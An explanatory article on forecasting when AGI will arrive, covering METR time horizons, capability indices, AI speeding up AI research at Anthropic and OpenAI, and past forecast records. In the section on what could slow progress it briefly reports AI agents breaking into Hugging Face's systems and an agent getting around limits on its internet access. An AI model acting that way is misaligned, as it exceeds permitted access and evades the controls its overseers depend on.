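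Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it later. The site combines the forecasts and scores forecasters once the outcome is known. In July 2026, about 1,800 people had answered its question about when weakly general AI will arrive. To meet its criteria, one system must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous pronouns, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. A second question has stricter criteria, including a harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The robot requirement probably explains much of the four-year gap between the two forecasts.

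### Extrapolating the time horizon

A simpler method is to extend a trend. The formula below estimates when METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, will reach some longer target:

t = T × log₂(H / h)

Here t is the waiting time, T is the time the horizon takes to double, H is the target horizon and h is the current one. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%. Going from 16 hours to 160 hours, or four working weeks for a person, at 50% success takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, which is about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

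METR's first paper found a doubling time of seven months, while the later version of its chart that Newsroom America describes gave four. The two rates produce these dates, treating "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16:

| Length of job | 50% success, doubling in 4 months | 50%, 7 months | 80%, 4 months | 80%, 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | August 2026 | December 2026 | April 2027 | February 2028 |
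| Four weeks (160 hours) | April 2027 | February 2028 | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | April 2030 | March 2029 | June 2031 |

For the one-year job, the slower doubling time adds 21 months at 50% success. Requiring 80% success adds two more doublings, or 8 to 14 months. Requiring 99% would add about 6.6 doublings instead of two, if METR's curve still holds at that level. That is more than two years at the faster rate and almost four at the slower one.

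The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. If growth starts in October 2026 from the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for real research tasks at OpenAI, AI would not be able to do the one-year job with 80% success until January 2031 at the faster rate or April 2034 at the slower one.

These dates can't be read as AGI forecasts without first deciding what length of task would count as AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) faced the same problem with a narrower milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. They tried to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, but found it unclear which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one does. They also report strong disagreement about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking,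 which leads to vastly different dates.

### Why a capability index cannot date AGI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model can therefore get a rating without taking every benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

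Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent trend.

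Forecasters could extend this line too, but nobody knows what score AGI would have. If scores rose 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, they would reach 180 in autumn 2027 and 200 in early 2029. Neither score corresponds to a known change in what a model can do. The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks, so a model could gain points for years and still be unable to learn a job from experience.

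### AI that speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of AGI in 2027 depend on *recursive self-improvement*, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each round doubles the speed of research. The next rounds take 6 months, 3 months and so on, so any number of rounds, including the first, takes less than 24 months in total. But if each round is also twice as hard as the last, every round takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

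The laboratories' own measures show that how they work is changing rapidly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and the percentages were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

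Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, likewise told the Financial Times that AI models increasingly help to build their successors and that this was driving the recent leap in Google's models. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Kavukcuoglu also promised to keep human oversight of the process because of the risk of losing control.

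METR did the most thorough outside study, examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

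The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic stated in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study.

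### Evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining

People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, but they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that this advantage would last.

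METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. According to a summary by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Choosing what to study may also be slow to automate, because it can take months to learn whether a new research direction works.

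Large gains in individual productivity do not speed up overall progress by the same amount. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's pace of progress only doubled. Some of the difference may come from parts of the work that faster programming doesn't shorten, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The staff may also have overestimated their productivity gains. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

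Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based only on Anthropic's public models, the acceleration could be a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that harder to argue. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) got a good fit by combining a jump at Mythos with growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump could come from training a much larger model and need not repeat.

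Naam points out that Anthropic was also partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation. A company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details would have shown other companies how to go faster. OpenAI's index suggests a much smaller change, since 16.4 points a year is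 about 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14. AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but one year of data from one company can't show that the process will reinforce itself.

### Turning acceleration into a date

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In a note added later, they explained that 2027 was the year they thought most likely when they wrote it, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

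METR's study persuaded the group to move its dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the increase. With the 1.9 figure, AI's contribution comes to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old pace. They then estimate when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive. At that point, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Several of their methods give a date:

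- Extending the recent improvement in *research taste*, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their earlier version of this method subtracts 1 from the gain, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and extends the time the remainder takes to double.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gives late 2027.
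- Running their full model, which includes the feedback loop, and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because they draw heavily on the same company's data. The last method also keeps only the matching runs, which are a small and unusual part of a model that had just made a poor prediction. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a slower pace in May, the predicted date moved later.

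The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, so the forecast moved by roughly three years, mainly because of a single report. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move closer but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small changes in an accelerating trend can greatly change the date.

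### What could slow progress

The AI Futures forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but AI companies had already paused some training in 2026. In August OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These interruptions were brief compared with the range of the forecasts, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November.

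A coordinated slowdown could matter more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. An agreement that halved the pace of progress for a year would delay AGI by about six months. A longer agreement would need a way to stop companies from continuing in private, since Anthropic's fastest progress came from models it had not released.

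Progress could also slow without anyone choosing to slow it, because of limits on chips, electricity and money, or because continual learning turns out to need a new method. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thoroughly METR could rule them out.

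### How well past forecasts have done

Predictions of human-level AI have often been far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent AI forecasts have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by 4 September, and only one had come true. It was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce. The site chooses the most publicized predictions, so AI forecasts in general probably come true more often than one time in five.

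Over shorter periods, though, most people have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months typically took between six and 18. Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, found that his own forecast from March 2025 had also been too slow.

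These results give us less reason to rely on the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050, since its panel consists of the kinds of people who underestimated recent progress. But they don't show that AGI is close, because someone can underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still expect AI to be able to do most jobs sooner than it will.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that the acceleration of research is now five months ahead of their scenario, *AI 2027*. Naam calculates that the same scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Both can be right, because Lifland and colleagues compare the speed of progress, while Naam compares what AI can reliably do at work.

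Forecasts are also hard to grade when they don't define the event. The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusual in grading its own predictions. It rated two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Lee points out that only one of its latest nine predictions, "AGI 2027", mentions AGI, and it doesn't define the term, so whoever grades it next year will have to choose a standard after seeing the result.

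Company leaders have a reason to predict rapid progress, because such predictions help them raise money. METR's study came out while Anthropic was preparing its listing, although METR reached its conclusions independently. Forecasters who want a slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project, also have a reason to stress how little time is left. According to 24matins, Hassabis has acknowledged that he speaks more urgently to make governments, economists and the public take the prospect of AGI more seriously.
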